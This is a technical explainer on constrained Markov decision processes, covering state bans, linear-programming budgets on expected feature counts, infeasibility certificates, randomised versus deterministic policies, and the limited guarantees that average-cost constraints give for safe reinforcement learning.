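Forbidding some states can exclude many others. Suppose that a drone can hover or move one kilometre towards or away from its base at each step, using one unit of charge. The only rule is that it must never have an empty battery away from the base. If it is two kilometres away with one unit left, every action breaks that rule, so this state is excluded too. Being three kilometres away with two units left is then also excluded, because the drone can do no better than move to the state just excluded. Continuing in this way, the flow equations exclude every state in which the drone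 has fewer units of charge than kilometres to the base, without a separate rule about turning back in time.

Now suppose that a gust of wind can double the charge needed for any kilometre, with probability 0.001 each time. The drone then needs twenty units instead of ten to be allowed ten kilometres from the base, because ten gusts in a row are possible. Under a hard ban, this event counts as much as a likely one, even though its probability is 10⁻³⁰ if gusts are independent.

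How much a state ban excludes also depends on the order of events in the model. In the driving example by Svegliato and colleagues, the car turns onto a road, sees whether pedestrian traffic is light or heavy, and then chooses its speed. One set of bans forbids high speed everywhere and normal speed in heavy traffic. Because the car sees the traffic first, it can still drive at normal speed when traffic is light. If it had to choose its speed before seeing the traffic, normal speed would lead to a forbidden state with probability 0.2, the chance of heavy traffic, so the same bans would force it to drive slowly on every road.

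Svegliato and colleagues also encode a state ban slightly differently. They require P(f|s,a) x(s,a) = 0 for every state-action pair (s,a) and every forbidden state f, which forbids entering f but not starting there. If a car starts on a forbidden level crossing, the constraint Σₐ x(f,a) = 0 leaves the program with no solution. Their constraint lets the car drive off, unless the engine might stall and leave it on the crossing for another step.

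### Deleting unsafe pairs in advance

An explicit procedure can find the same exclusions before anyone solves a linear program. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, describe one for model checking, the automatic verification of system designs. It works as follows:

1. Start with the set of forbidden states.
2. Add every state in which each available action has some chance of leading into the set.
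3. Repeat step 2 until no more states join.

The remaining states are exactly those from which some policy avoids the forbidden states with certainty. In these states, we delete every action that could lead to a removed state.

The linear program rules out the same actions and states as the procedure. Each round of the procedure repeats the argument from the flow equations, so the program's constraints force the variables for every deleted action and state to zero. Every remaining state has at least one action that leads only to remaining states, so the remaining states and actions form a complete, smaller MDP. If the process always starts in one of these states, the program has a solution, and a deterministic policy is optimal.

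The procedure depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Forejt and colleagues note that running such checks first can reduce round-off errors and save time. Round-off matters for bans because numerical solvers accept small violations, often up to about 10⁻⁶. If an action leads to a forbidden state with probability 10⁻⁸, a solver may treat its contribution as zero and keep the action. Deleting the action in advance prevents this. The procedure also covers every state, including those that the optimal policy never visits, so the programmer can use it to find which actions are safe to fill in there.

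Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, store the same information in what they call a barrier function. It equals 0 for a state-action pair after which some policy can still avoid every violation, and minus infinity for any other pair. Adding it to the value of each action gives unsafe actions a value of minus infinity. The barrier function doesn't depend on the rewards, so a designer can change the rewards without recomputing it.

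Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar recursion to infer bans from demonstrations. If transitions are deterministic, they remove every action that leads to a state with no permitted actions, and repeat. If transitions are random, they suggest instead keeping the risky action, setting its probability of entering such a state to zero, and scaling up its other probabilities. They reason that people select successful demonstrations, so the recordings never show the unlucky outcomes.

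For example, suppose the courier chooses each route equally often and we keep only the runs that avoid Plaza. The short route then makes up 21% of the recordings, the middle route 37% and the long route 42%, and in these recordings no route leads to Plaza. Scobee and Sastry stress that their adjusted probabilities describe only the recorded behaviour, not the real system. Anyone who planned with them would conclude that all three routes remain open when Plaza is forbidden.

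### Bans that no policy can obey

A ban on a state makes the program infeasible if the process may start in that state or if every policy has some chance of reaching it. But a ban may remove only one action, as in a running example in the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues. A system sets up a task and then attempts it by a safe or a risky procedure. The risky procedure succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the system back to the start. Banning the failure state rules out the risky procedure, but the system can still repeat the safe one until it succeeds.

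In a second version of the example, the safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, returns to the start with probability 0.6 and fails with probability 0.1. Both procedures can now lead to failure, so the ban excludes both. That leaves no permitted action after the set-up step, so the ban also excludes that step and the start, and no policy can obey it. The system's best option is to always use the safe procedure, which eventually fails with probability 0.25.

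If the solver reports infeasibility, the designer learns before deployment that the rule and the model conflict, but not which of the two is wrong.

### Proving that a ban is impossible

A solver could report infeasibility because of a bug. Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, provides a proof of infeasibility that anyone can check. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) uses the version in which there is a z ≥ 0 with Az ≤ b exactly when there is no y ≥ 0 with yA ≥ 0 and yb < 0. So if a system of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted combination of them is an obvious contradiction, and the weights y are the certificate.

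Suppose that roadworks close the courier's long route while the ban on Plaza stays in force. The flow equations become

x(Depot,short) + x(Depot,middle) = 1,

0.4 x(Depot,short) + 0.1 x(Depot,middle) = 0.

Multiplying the first equation by 0.1 and subtracting the second gives −0.3 x(Depot,short) = 0.1, which is impossible because x can't be negative.

In general, a certificate against a state ban consists of one number w(s) for each state, such that

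w(s) ≤ γ Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′) for every permitted pair (s,a), and Σ μ(s) w(s) > 0.

If we multiply each flow equation by its w(s) and add the equations, as in the derivation of the dual program, one side of the result can't be positive but the other side is, which is a contradiction. If no w(s) is negative and w(f) = 1 for the forbidden state f, then Σ μ(s) w(s) is also a lower bound on the discounted number of visits to f. In the example, w(Plaza) = 1, w(Depot) = 0.1, and w = 0 after the end of the job, which gives a bound of 0.1. The middle route attains this bound.

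Funke and colleagues work without discounting and certify bounds on the probability of ever reaching a state. To prove that every policy reaches f with probability at least λ, they also assign a number to each state. The number must be at least λ at the start, and no action may lower it on average. It is 1 in f and 0 wherever else the process ends. For the unreliable system, we can assign 0.25 to the start and to the state after the set-up step. The safe procedure then gives an average of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.25 and the risky one gives 0.5, so every policy fails with probability at least 0.25.

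This method requires that every policy eventually reach either f or the other end state. Otherwise, any number would pass the test for a state that the process can never leave, even if that state is perfectly safe. The paper mentions a standard way to prepare other models to meet this condition.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends these certificates to requirements on the probabilities of reaching several sets of states at once. It notes that a certificate is easier to check than a policy, because checking a policy requires first computing the probabilities it produces. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adapts the certificates to prove the bounds for every state, not only for the start, by replacing the starting distribution in the flow constraint with a weight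 of 1 on every state.

### What to do when a ban is impossible

One option is to minimise the risk before considering the reward, which takes two linear programs. The first finds b*, the minimum expected number of visits to f. The second maximises the reward among the policies whose expected number of visits is at most b*. For the courier with the long route closed, b* is 0.1, and the second program selects the middle route followed by "push", with value 7.

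Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, use this kind of ordering for problems with dead ends, which are states from which the goal can't be reached. Their example is an ascent of Mount Everest. If death has infinite cost and every plan risks it, every plan has infinite expected cost, so minimising expected cost can't distinguish between them. Their algorithm therefore first finds the actions that maximise the probability of reaching the summit, then uses only those actions to minimise the expected cost over successful runs. It ignores the cost of failed runs, which is reasonable for fatal accidents but not for a delivery company that also pays for its failed deliveries. Such problems can be slow to solve, but Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, report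 speedups of up to ten times over the best earlier methods.

Putting risk first can sacrifice a lot of reward. Suppose the courier has another route with reward 0 that leads to Plaza with probability 0.124 instead of 0.125. Under this ordering, the courier must take that route, giving up almost all the reward for one fewer visit to Plaza per thousand trips.

Discounting causes a separate problem because later visits count less. If the robot could idle at Depot, ten idle steps before the short route would reduce its discounted number of visits to Plaza from 0.4 to about 0.04, but it would be just as likely to end up there. The method of Kolobov and colleagues avoids this by using the undiscounted probability.

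The designer can also replace the ban with a small budget. For the courier without the long route, any budget below 0.1 is still infeasible, and a larger one lets the robot take the short route some of the time. The first of the two linear programs therefore also gives the smallest feasible budget.

This budget limits an average. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, instead limit the number of violations in every single run. The smallest limit that the decision maker can guarantee after taking action a in state s satisfies

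k(s,a) = max over possible s′ of [ d(s,a,s′) + min over a′ of k(s′,a′) ],

where d is 1 if the transition can cause a violation and 0 otherwise. The maximum allows for the worst luck, and the minimum assumes the best later choice. Starting from k = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly gives the right limits. The pairs with k = 0 are the ones that survive a hard ban. If each entry into Plaza is a violation, both the short and the middle route have k = 1, since either may lead there once. This kind of limit can't tell the two routes apart, although one is four times as likely to lead to Plaza.

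Sometimes the problem is in the model. Svegliato and colleagues call a system "unrealizable" if no policy satisfies its ethical rule, and suggest that developers then reconsider the system's moral implications. The developers can extend the model or adjust the rule if they judge it safe. For example, the ban on Plaza may exist only because of the lunchtime crowd. If the short route reaches the square at lunchtime and the middle route reaches it an hour later, the modeller can split Plaza into a crowded and a quiet state and ban only the crowded one, which makes the middle route legal again.

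The model may also lack a way to stop. Kolobov and colleagues describe a traveller who can reach a concert only by an expensive private jet or by a cheap flight with a risky connection. The traveller can also stay at home and lose the price of the ticket, which amounts to an extra action that ends the process at a fixed cost. Similarly, the courier could refuse the parcel, which would satisfy the ban on Plaza but earn nothing. Adding such an action helps only if the real system can stop safely, which is not the case for climbers halfway up Everest.

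Some methods of estimating transition probabilities from data give every transition a small positive probability, which makes every state ban infeasible.

### Bans on features and budgets of zero

Many rules forbid a range of values instead of a particular state or action. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h, applied to a road with a limit of 100 km/h. Let φ(s,a) be the number of km/h above the limit, or 0 if the car is within it. They define a ban on φ as a ban on all state-action pairs with φ(s,a) > 0. State and action bans are special cases. Several bans combined forbid every pair that at least one of them forbids.

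A budget of zero on φ has the same effect as the ban, provided that φ is never negative. The budget requires

Σ φ(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ 0.

The terms on the left are all nonnegative and their sum can't exceed zero, so each term must be zero. Therefore x(s,a) = 0 wherever φ(s,a) is positive, however small φ(s,a) is. Exceeding the speed limit by 1 km/h is ruled out just as exceeding it by 50 km/h is. One such inequality can replace any number of separate bans, because a sum of nonnegative features is zero only if every feature is zero.

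The discount factor for φ doesn't matter either, as long as it is positive. A violation far in the future may add very little to the discounted count, but any positive amount exceeds a limit of zero. Bans therefore don't have to meet the requirement that the reward and the limited quantities share a discount factor.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to state a safety constraint. Some limit the expected total of a safety cost, some limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and some require the cost to stay at or below a threshold at every step with probability 1. With positive thresholds, these constraints can permit very different policies. If the thresholds are all zero and the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, all seven require the system never to enter an unsafe state.

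Banning an action with a budget of zero relies on the cost never being negative, and Wachi and colleagues note that their analysis depends on an assumption of this kind. Suppose instead that an operator measures the courier's rudeness with a feature that equals 1 for pushing and −1 for waiting, and sets a budget of zero. The constraint is then x(Plaza,push) ≤ x(Plaza,wait). The best policy takes the short route and, in Plaza, pushes half the time. Its rudeness score is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and its value is 8 + 5 × 0.2 = 9, whereas a real ban on pushing gives 8.

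A budget of zero also fails to ban actions when the feature φ is a net quantity, such as a vehicle's energy consumption minus the energy it recovers by braking, because negative values can offset positive ones. A budget of zero on the positive part, max(φ(s,a), 0), restores the ban.

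## How does the program limit an expected feature count?

A budget above zero allows a policy to do some of what φ counts, but limits how much it does on average. A feature count is a weighted sum of the entries of x, so the budget adds one linear inequality to the program:

Σ φ(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ b.

Suppose that the courier may visit Plaza at most 0.25 times, in discounted expectation. Here φ is 1 for both actions in Plaza and 0 elsewhere. By the flow equation for Plaza, the inequality becomes

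0.4 x(Depot,short) + 0.1 x(Depot,middle) ≤ 0.25.

Pushing adds no more to this feature count than waiting does, so the robot still pushes whenever it is in Plaza. The objective is again 10 x(Depot,short) + 7 x(Depot,middle) + 5 x(Depot,long). Always taking the short route exceeds the limit, while always taking the middle route uses less than half of it. Taking each with probability 0.5 gives a count of exactly 0.25 and a value of 8.5.

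No policy within the limit does better. The value of each route is at most 6 plus 10 times its count. This bound is 10 for the short route, 7 for the middle route and 6 for the long route, which has a value of only 5. The same formula bounds the value of any mixture of routes, so a policy with a count of at most 0.25 has a value of at most 6 + 2.5 = 8.5. The best deterministic policy within the limit is "middle, then push", with a value of 7.

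### Feature counts as targets

Apprenticeship learning, where a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, also relies on feature counts. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call them "feature expectations". Their main example is driving, where features might record whether the car has just collided with another or is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng doubt that anyone can write down exactly how a good driver weighs such features, so they assume only that the true reward is some weighted sum of them. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature counts, so two policies with equal counts have equal values, whatever the weights. A learner that matches the expert's counts therefore does as well as the expert without learning the weights.

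Syed and colleagues put this idea into the occupancy program. Let Eᵢ be the expert's count of feature i, estimated from the demonstrations. The program keeps the flow equations and adds one new variable, B:

maximise B subject to Σ φᵢ(s,a) x(s,a) − Eᵢ ≥ B for every feature i.

These inequalities are lower limits on feature counts, and the program raises them all together as far as possible. If the estimates are exact, the expert's policy achieves B = 0, so the largest B is never negative. Syed and colleagues assume that the unknown weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the learner's value exceeds the expert's by at least B. The learner can therefore do better than a poor expert, whereas matching the counts would only reproduce the expert's performance.

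### Ratios and action probabilities

Some limits look nonlinear but become linear after multiplying out. Suppose that a car may have at most 0.01 near misses per kilometre. If m(s,a) is the expected number of near misses and d(s,a) the distance driven, the rule is

Σ m(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ 0.01 Σ d(s,a) x(s,a),

which is a budget of zero on the feature m − 0.01d. It limits the ratio of two expected totals, not the average of each trip's own ratio. A car could satisfy it by driving extra kilometres on empty roads, so the designer may need a separate limit on distance.

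Limits on action probabilities work in the same way. The policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a)/X(s), where X(s) is the total number of visits to s. To keep this probability at or below 0.1, require

x(s,a) ≤ 0.1 Σ x(s,a′),

with the sum over all actions a′ in s. Like a ban, this limit doesn't restrict the policy in states that it never visits.

The budget on the courier's rudeness score amounted to a limit of this type, because it let the robot push on at most half of its visits to Plaza.

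Some other natural rules stay nonlinear. For example, if a sensor can't tell states s and s′ apart, the policy must take each action with the same probability in both. This requires x(s,a) X(s′) = x(s′,a) X(s), and no rearrangement removes the products of unknowns.

### How much randomisation is necessary?

A hard ban restricts the program to a face of the occupancy polytope, and every vertex of that face is a deterministic policy. A positive limit on an expected feature count can cut through the interior of the polytope and create a new vertex wherever it crosses an edge. The courier's best policy is one of these new vertices, halfway along the edge between the policies "short, then push" and "middle, then push".

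With K budgets, some optimal policy needs at most K more actions than a deterministic policy does. To prove this, add a variable uᵢ ≥ 0 to each budget for the part that the policy leaves unused, which turns the inequality into an equation:

Σ φᵢ(s,a) x(s,a) + uᵢ = bᵢ.

The program now has |S| flow equations and K budget equations, so a vertex has at most |S| + K positive variables. If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one of them, which leaves at most K for additional actions. If the policy never visits some states, their flow equations contain no positive variables and reduce to 0 = 0, so we can drop them and apply the same count to the remaining states. Each budget that the policy doesn't use up has a positive uᵢ, which counts toward the K, so only budgets that it uses up completely can add an action.

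In the warehouse model with 10,000 states, a policy for three budgets needs to randomise in at most three states. Luo and Pappas give a practical example for long-run averages, where a sensor saves energy by transmitting only some of the time. The deterministic policies at the vertices of the set of best trade-offs are threshold policies. Neighbouring policies differ in a single state, so a policy on the edge between two of them randomises only in that state.

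The bound applies to vertices, so if several policies are optimal, a solver that doesn't stop at a vertex may return one that randomises more than necessary. Each added inequality also raises the bound, so limiting an action's probability in each of 10,000 states can lead to randomisation in all of them.

The fact that some vertex is always optimal also helps in analysing learning. Randomised policies form a continuum, so some suboptimal policies are arbitrarily close to the optimum. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) therefore compares only the vertices, of which there are finitely many, and uses the gap between the best vertex and the others to measure how hard a problem is to learn.

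### Randomising at each visit or once at the start

With a randomized stationary policy, the agent draws a new action each time it visits a state. Abbeel and Ng instead describe drawing one policy at random at the start of a run and following it to the end. The expected feature counts of this mixture are the averages of its policies' expected feature counts, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy.

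Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, prove that every feasible problem with K budgets has an optimal mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies. They also show that these policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove the same K + 1 limit for undiscounted totals and infinitely many states, under the conditions described earlier.

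If the courier has a second budget, of 0.1 on the discounted number of pushes, the best stationary policy still takes the short and middle routes with probability 0.5 each. Its discounted number of visits to Plaza is 0.25, so it pushes with probability 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 at each visit. The policy's value is 7.75. With two budgets, it randomises in two states, the most that the bound allows.

The algorithm of Denardo and colleagues turns this policy into a mixture by removing one deterministic policy at a time:

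1. Start with "short, then push", which takes the short route once and pushes 0.4 times. The stationary policy does these things 0.5 and 0.1 times. The largest weight that fits is the smaller of 0.5/1 and 0.1/0.4, which is 0.25.
2. That weight accounts for all the pushing, so switch to waiting in Plaza. The short route has 0.25 left, which is the weight of "short, then wait".
3. Give the remaining weight of 0.5 to "middle, then wait".

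| Policy | Weight | Plaza visits | Pushes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, then push | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| short, then wait | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 8 |
| middle, then wait | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Weighted average | | 0.25 | 0.1 | 7.75 |

The robot draws the pushing policy in a quarter of the runs, but those runs account for 0.4 of the visits to Plaza, which matches the stationary policy's probability.

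If the policy randomises in only one state s, there is a direct formula. The weight of action a at the start of the run is

x(s,a) / Xₐ(s),

where Xₐ(s) is the number of visits to s if the policy always took a there and stayed the same elsewhere. For example, suppose that the robot always takes the short route and can either push or circle back to Plaza, with no budgets. If it tosses a fair coin at each visit, it visits Plaza 0.4/(1 − 0.4) = 2/3 times and takes each action 1/3 times. A robot that always pushes visits Plaza 0.4 times and one that always circles visits it 2 times. The weights are therefore (1/3)/0.4 = 5/6 for pushing and (1/3)/2 = 1/6 for circling.

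The two robots have the same occupancy measure, but their runs are very different. A robot that tosses a coin at each visit will almost certainly leave the square soon. A robot that draws its policy at the start has a one-in-six chance of circling forever once it is in Plaza. Denardo and colleagues point out that some stationary policies have no equivalent mixture if we compare the probabilities of whole runs instead of occupancy measures.

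A policy can also randomise only early in the run, whereas a stationary policy may have to keep randomising for ever. For problems with K budgets, Denardo and colleagues recall a theorem by Feinberg and Adam Shwartz that some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary after a fixed number of steps, and before then uses at most K actions more than a deterministic policy would. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), where the theorem appeared, notes that the number of budgets then limits the amount of randomisation in any run.

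### Rounding to the likeliest action

Always taking the action to which the program's solution gives the highest probability can break the limit or lower the value. With a limit of 0.3 on expected visits to Plaza, the best policy takes the short route with probability 2/3 and the middle route with probability 1/3, for a value of 9. The rounded policy always takes the short route, which raises the expected count to 0.4. With a limit of 0.2, the best policy takes the short route with probability 1/3 and the middle route with probability 2/3. The rounded policy then always takes the middle route, which stays within the limit but has a value of 7 instead of 8.

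A similar problem occurs in learning systems that add random noise to their actions during training and run without it afterwards. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, train a controller for a hybrid heavy-duty vehicle whose battery must end each trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. With their earlier method, the noisy training runs kept meeting this requirement, so the algorithm gradually reduced the penalty for violating it to almost nothing. When the controller then ran without noise, it ended trips with the charge outside the allowed range.

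Rownak and colleagues prove that the violation without noise is at most the average violation with noise plus an extra term. This term grows with the variance of the noise and with the curvature of the final charge as a function of the actions. If the final charge depends linearly on the actions, the term is zero, so switching off the noise doesn't raise the violation above its noisy average. Their new method keeps the penalty at or above a fixed minimum. In a representative training run, it kept all 32 tested trade-offs between fuel, emissions and wear within the band on six driving cycles.

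The vehicle's controller can at least replace a range of engine powers with their average, but the courier has to choose either the short route or the middle one because there is no route halfway between them.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) aims for a good deterministic policy from the start. Its algorithm also trains with noise and then switches it off. The paper proves that, under stated conditions on the noise and on the shape of the learning problem, the result approaches the best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraints. But even that policy may be much worse than the best randomised one.

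### Finding a good deterministic policy

Restricting the program to deterministic policies removes the convexity that makes it easy to solve. Eugene Feinberg's 2000 paper *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proved that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard. With two limits, even finding a deterministic stationary policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

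The proof uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network of one-way roads that visit every town exactly once. Deciding whether a network has one is a classic hard problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* turns it into a problem about limiting an expected feature count. Each town becomes a state and each road out of it an action. The process starts in a town s₀, the discount factor is 1/2, and φ counts the visits to s₀.

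A deterministic stationary policy always leaves a town by the same road. Either it never returns to s₀, and its count is 1, or it returns every m steps, and its count is

1 + 2⁻ᵐ + 2⁻²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − 2⁻ᵐ).

In a network of four towns, the expected feature count is 4/3 for a loop of two towns, 8/7 for three and 16/15 for all four. If the count must be at most 16/15 and at least 16/15, the only deterministic policies that satisfy both limits are loops through all four towns, which are Hamiltonian cycles. A fast general method for finding feasible deterministic policies would therefore find Hamiltonian cycles quickly.

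A randomised policy can easily meet the same limits. If the network has a loop of two towns through s₀ and a way to leave s₀ for good, the traveller can choose the loop with probability 0.2 at the start and otherwise leave. The expected count is 0.2 × 4/3 + 0.8 × 1 = 16/15, but the traveller never visits all four towns in one round trip.

With only one budget, checking feasibility is easy, because minimising the count is an ordinary MDP problem with a deterministic solution. Finding the best deterministic policy remains hard, because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case. There, items come up one at a time, and the policy takes or leaves each one to get the most valuable set under a weight limit.

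*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that nevertheless gets close to the optimum when there is one budget. The algorithm reverses the problem, minimising the cost subject to a minimum value. It adds to each state the value that the policy still has to achieve from there, and rounds these values to limit how many different ones there are. The running time grows only polynomially as the problem gets larger or the allowed error gets smaller. The method doesn't extend to two or more budgets, where even approximate solutions are provably hard to find.

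For models of moderate size, an integer program can find the exact optimum. It adds a binary variable z(s,a) for each state-action pair, requires these variables to sum to 1 in each state, and adds the constraint x(s,a) ≤ z(s,a)/(1−γ), so that only one action is available in each state. McMahan lists integer programs of this general type among the exact but slow methods.

Budgets with different discount factors cause another kind of hardness, which randomisation doesn't remove. Feinberg's theorem on feasibility, described earlier, is one example. The same 2000 paper also proves that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard if the objective is a weighted sum of totals with different discount factors. Such models arise in production and in applications with several time scales, according to *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995).

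### The starting distribution

Because a budget limits an average over all runs, the best policy can depend on how often each start occurs, as in the example with Left and Right. If β is the probability of starting in Left and q the probability of moving right from there, the constraint is

(1 − β) − βq ≥ 0.

The best policy uses the largest permitted q, which is (1 − β)/β if β is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

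Suppose an engineer solves the program for β = 0.75 and gets q = 1/3, but in practice 90% of runs start in Left. The average score on the second scale is then 0.1 − 0.9 × 1/3 = −0.2, which violates the constraint. Only a policy that never moves right satisfies the constraint for every starting distribution. At β = 0.75 its value is 0.25, half that of the best policy. By contrast, a ban that holds with probability 1 for one starting distribution also holds for any other that uses only the same starting states.

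Good luck can also offset bad luck within a run. The courier's budget of 0.25 applies at Depot, before the robot knows whether it will end up in Plaza. If it does end up there, the limit doesn't require it to be more careful. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies a stricter rule, which requires that after every history that can occur, the expected discounted cost from then on stays within a limit for the current state.

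Under this rule, the best policy may not be stationary. In an example by Gan and Mandal, a process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and then always moves to s₃. In s₃, the first of two actions has reward 1 and cost 1, and the second has reward 0 and cost 0. The cost limit is 0 in s₁ and 1 in the other two states. A stationary policy must act the same way in s₃ wherever the process started, so it can never take the first action, and its value is 0. A policy with memory can take the first action only after a start in s₂, which gives a value of γ/2, or 0.4 with γ = 0.8.

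Gan and Mandal prove that even approximating the best stationary policy is NP-hard under this rule. Policies with memory are easier to compute. The algorithm computes which pairs of future reward and future cost are achievable from each state. The policy needs to store only one such pair as its current target, which it updates after each step. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and produces a nearly optimal policy that exceeds each limit by at most a small chosen amount.

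### Objections to randomised behaviour

Many people dislike the idea of a safety-critical machine that acts at random. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes, and argues that deterministic policies are more predictable and make it easier for several machines to coordinate. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website where a die decides what each customer sees. Engineers can make such choices reproducible by storing the pseudorandom numbers, but that doesn't explain to a customer why they got a worse offer than someone else.

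Drawing the policy at the start of each run answers part of the objection, because the car then follows one plan for the whole trip and an engineer can explain each action by that plan. But who gets which plan still depends on chance. Syed and colleagues prefer stationary policies to mixtures because stationary policies are simpler to describe and more intuitive. The courier's operator could also avoid chance by taking the short route on even days and the middle route on odd days. The expected count over an even day and an odd day would average exactly 0.25, and the people in the square could see which days are busier.

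Requiring a deterministic policy can reduce the value substantially. For the courier with a budget of 0.25, the value falls from 8.5 to 7. In the example with Left and Right, when β = 0.51, the best policy moves right with probability 0.96 and has a value of 0.98. The only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint always stays in Left and has a value of 0.49, the lowest of any policy.

If people object to randomisation because each run should be safe, the problem is that the budget limits only an average. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if a running total must instead stay within its limit at every step of every possible run, a deterministic policy does as well as any randomised one. A randomised policy is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic policies that may use memory. If every run of the lottery stays within the limit, so does every policy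 in it, and at least one of these policies has a value no lower than the average. A limit on an average makes randomisation useful because runs with low counts can offset runs with high ones.

The operator may also care more about avoiding randomisation than about the exact budget. If the operator chose 0.25 only because it was a round number, 0.1 or 0.4 might do just as well. The courier's best policy is deterministic with either budget.

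## What does a limit on an expected count guarantee?

A budget of 0.25 on visits to Plaza limits only the average discounted number of visits per run. The person who sets the limit may instead want the robot to enter Plaza in at most a quarter of runs, to have a small risk of a visit at every step, or never to exceed a certain number of visits in a single run.

These guarantees are different. Suppose that a process lasts ten steps, that a violation is possible at each of them, and that γ = 0.9. The following patterns all have an average of one violation per run before discounting:

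| Pattern | Discounted count | Probability of any violation | Highest risk at one step | Most violations in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run in ten violates at every step | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Every run violates once, at a random step | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Every run violates once, at the last step | 0.39 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A budget of 0.4 permits only the last pattern, in which a violation is certain. A hard ban excludes all three patterns because it holds on every run.

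### Late violations

A visit to Plaza adds 0.8 to the courier's discounted count, so a count of 0.25 means the robot enters Plaza with probability 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125. An operator who wants a probability of at most 0.25 has to set the budget to 0.2, which lowers the best value from 8.5 to 8.

The gap grows with the delay. With γ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen at step 50 adds only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, to the count, so a limit of 0.01 permits it.

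Discounting gives the right probability only if γ describes a real chance of interruption. If the courier's job has a 0.2 probability of being called off before the second step, the robot enters Plaza in 0.8 × 0.3125 = 25% of runs.

If a process ends by a known step T, a smaller budget can offset the discounting. Every violation adds at least γᵀ to the count, so a budget of δγᵀ keeps the probability of any violation at or below δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an equivalent correction for a constraint that subtracts 1 for each unsafe step and adds a small fixed amount for every step. Without the correction, the probability can exceed δ by an amount roughly proportional to δT(1−γ).

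The corrected budget can be very strict. For γ = 0.9, T = 50 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.0005, so a policy that risks a violation only at the first step may violate with probability at most about 0.0005, instead of 0.1. Even without discounting, a budget of δ is stricter than a limit of δ on the probability of any violation, because repeated violations in one run each add to the count.

### Rare runs with many violations

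A policy can also meet a limit on the average and still have a few very bad runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

A budget gives some protection against bad runs. If a count is never negative and its average is at most b, then at most a fraction b/k of runs have a count of k or more (Markov's inequality). For the same reason, the worst tenth of runs can average at most 10b, which is 250 for a budget of 25.

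Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per run. In the worst tenth of runs, the cost averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the trained policies also exceeded the budget on average across all runs, so the training had failed to meet even the weaker constraint on average cost. The exception was an algorithm called CPO on one task, where the cost averaged 19 across all runs and 139 in the worst tenth. It also earned a reward of only about 3, compared with 25 for the best algorithms.

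Stricter training didn't solve the problem on the navigation tasks with many hazards. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint, including one that adds the remaining budget to the state. As the constraints became stricter, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of runs stayed far above the budget. On two simulated running tasks, however, several methods brought the worst tenth within the budget and kept the reward high. One of them only lowered the budget on the average during training. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that stricter training works where a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding.

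### Counting only the first violation

A linear program can limit the probability of any violation if the state records whether one has already happened. Make two copies of every state, "clean" and "flagged". A run starts clean, moves to the flagged copy at its first violation, and never returns. If violations mean entering a state f, and no run starts there, the constraint is

Σ P(f|s,a) x((s,clean),a) ≤ δ,

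with γ = 1. Each run can move from clean to flagged at most once, so the expected number of such moves is the probability of ever entering f. The flag at most doubles the number of variables and flow equations, and the limit is still a single inequality.

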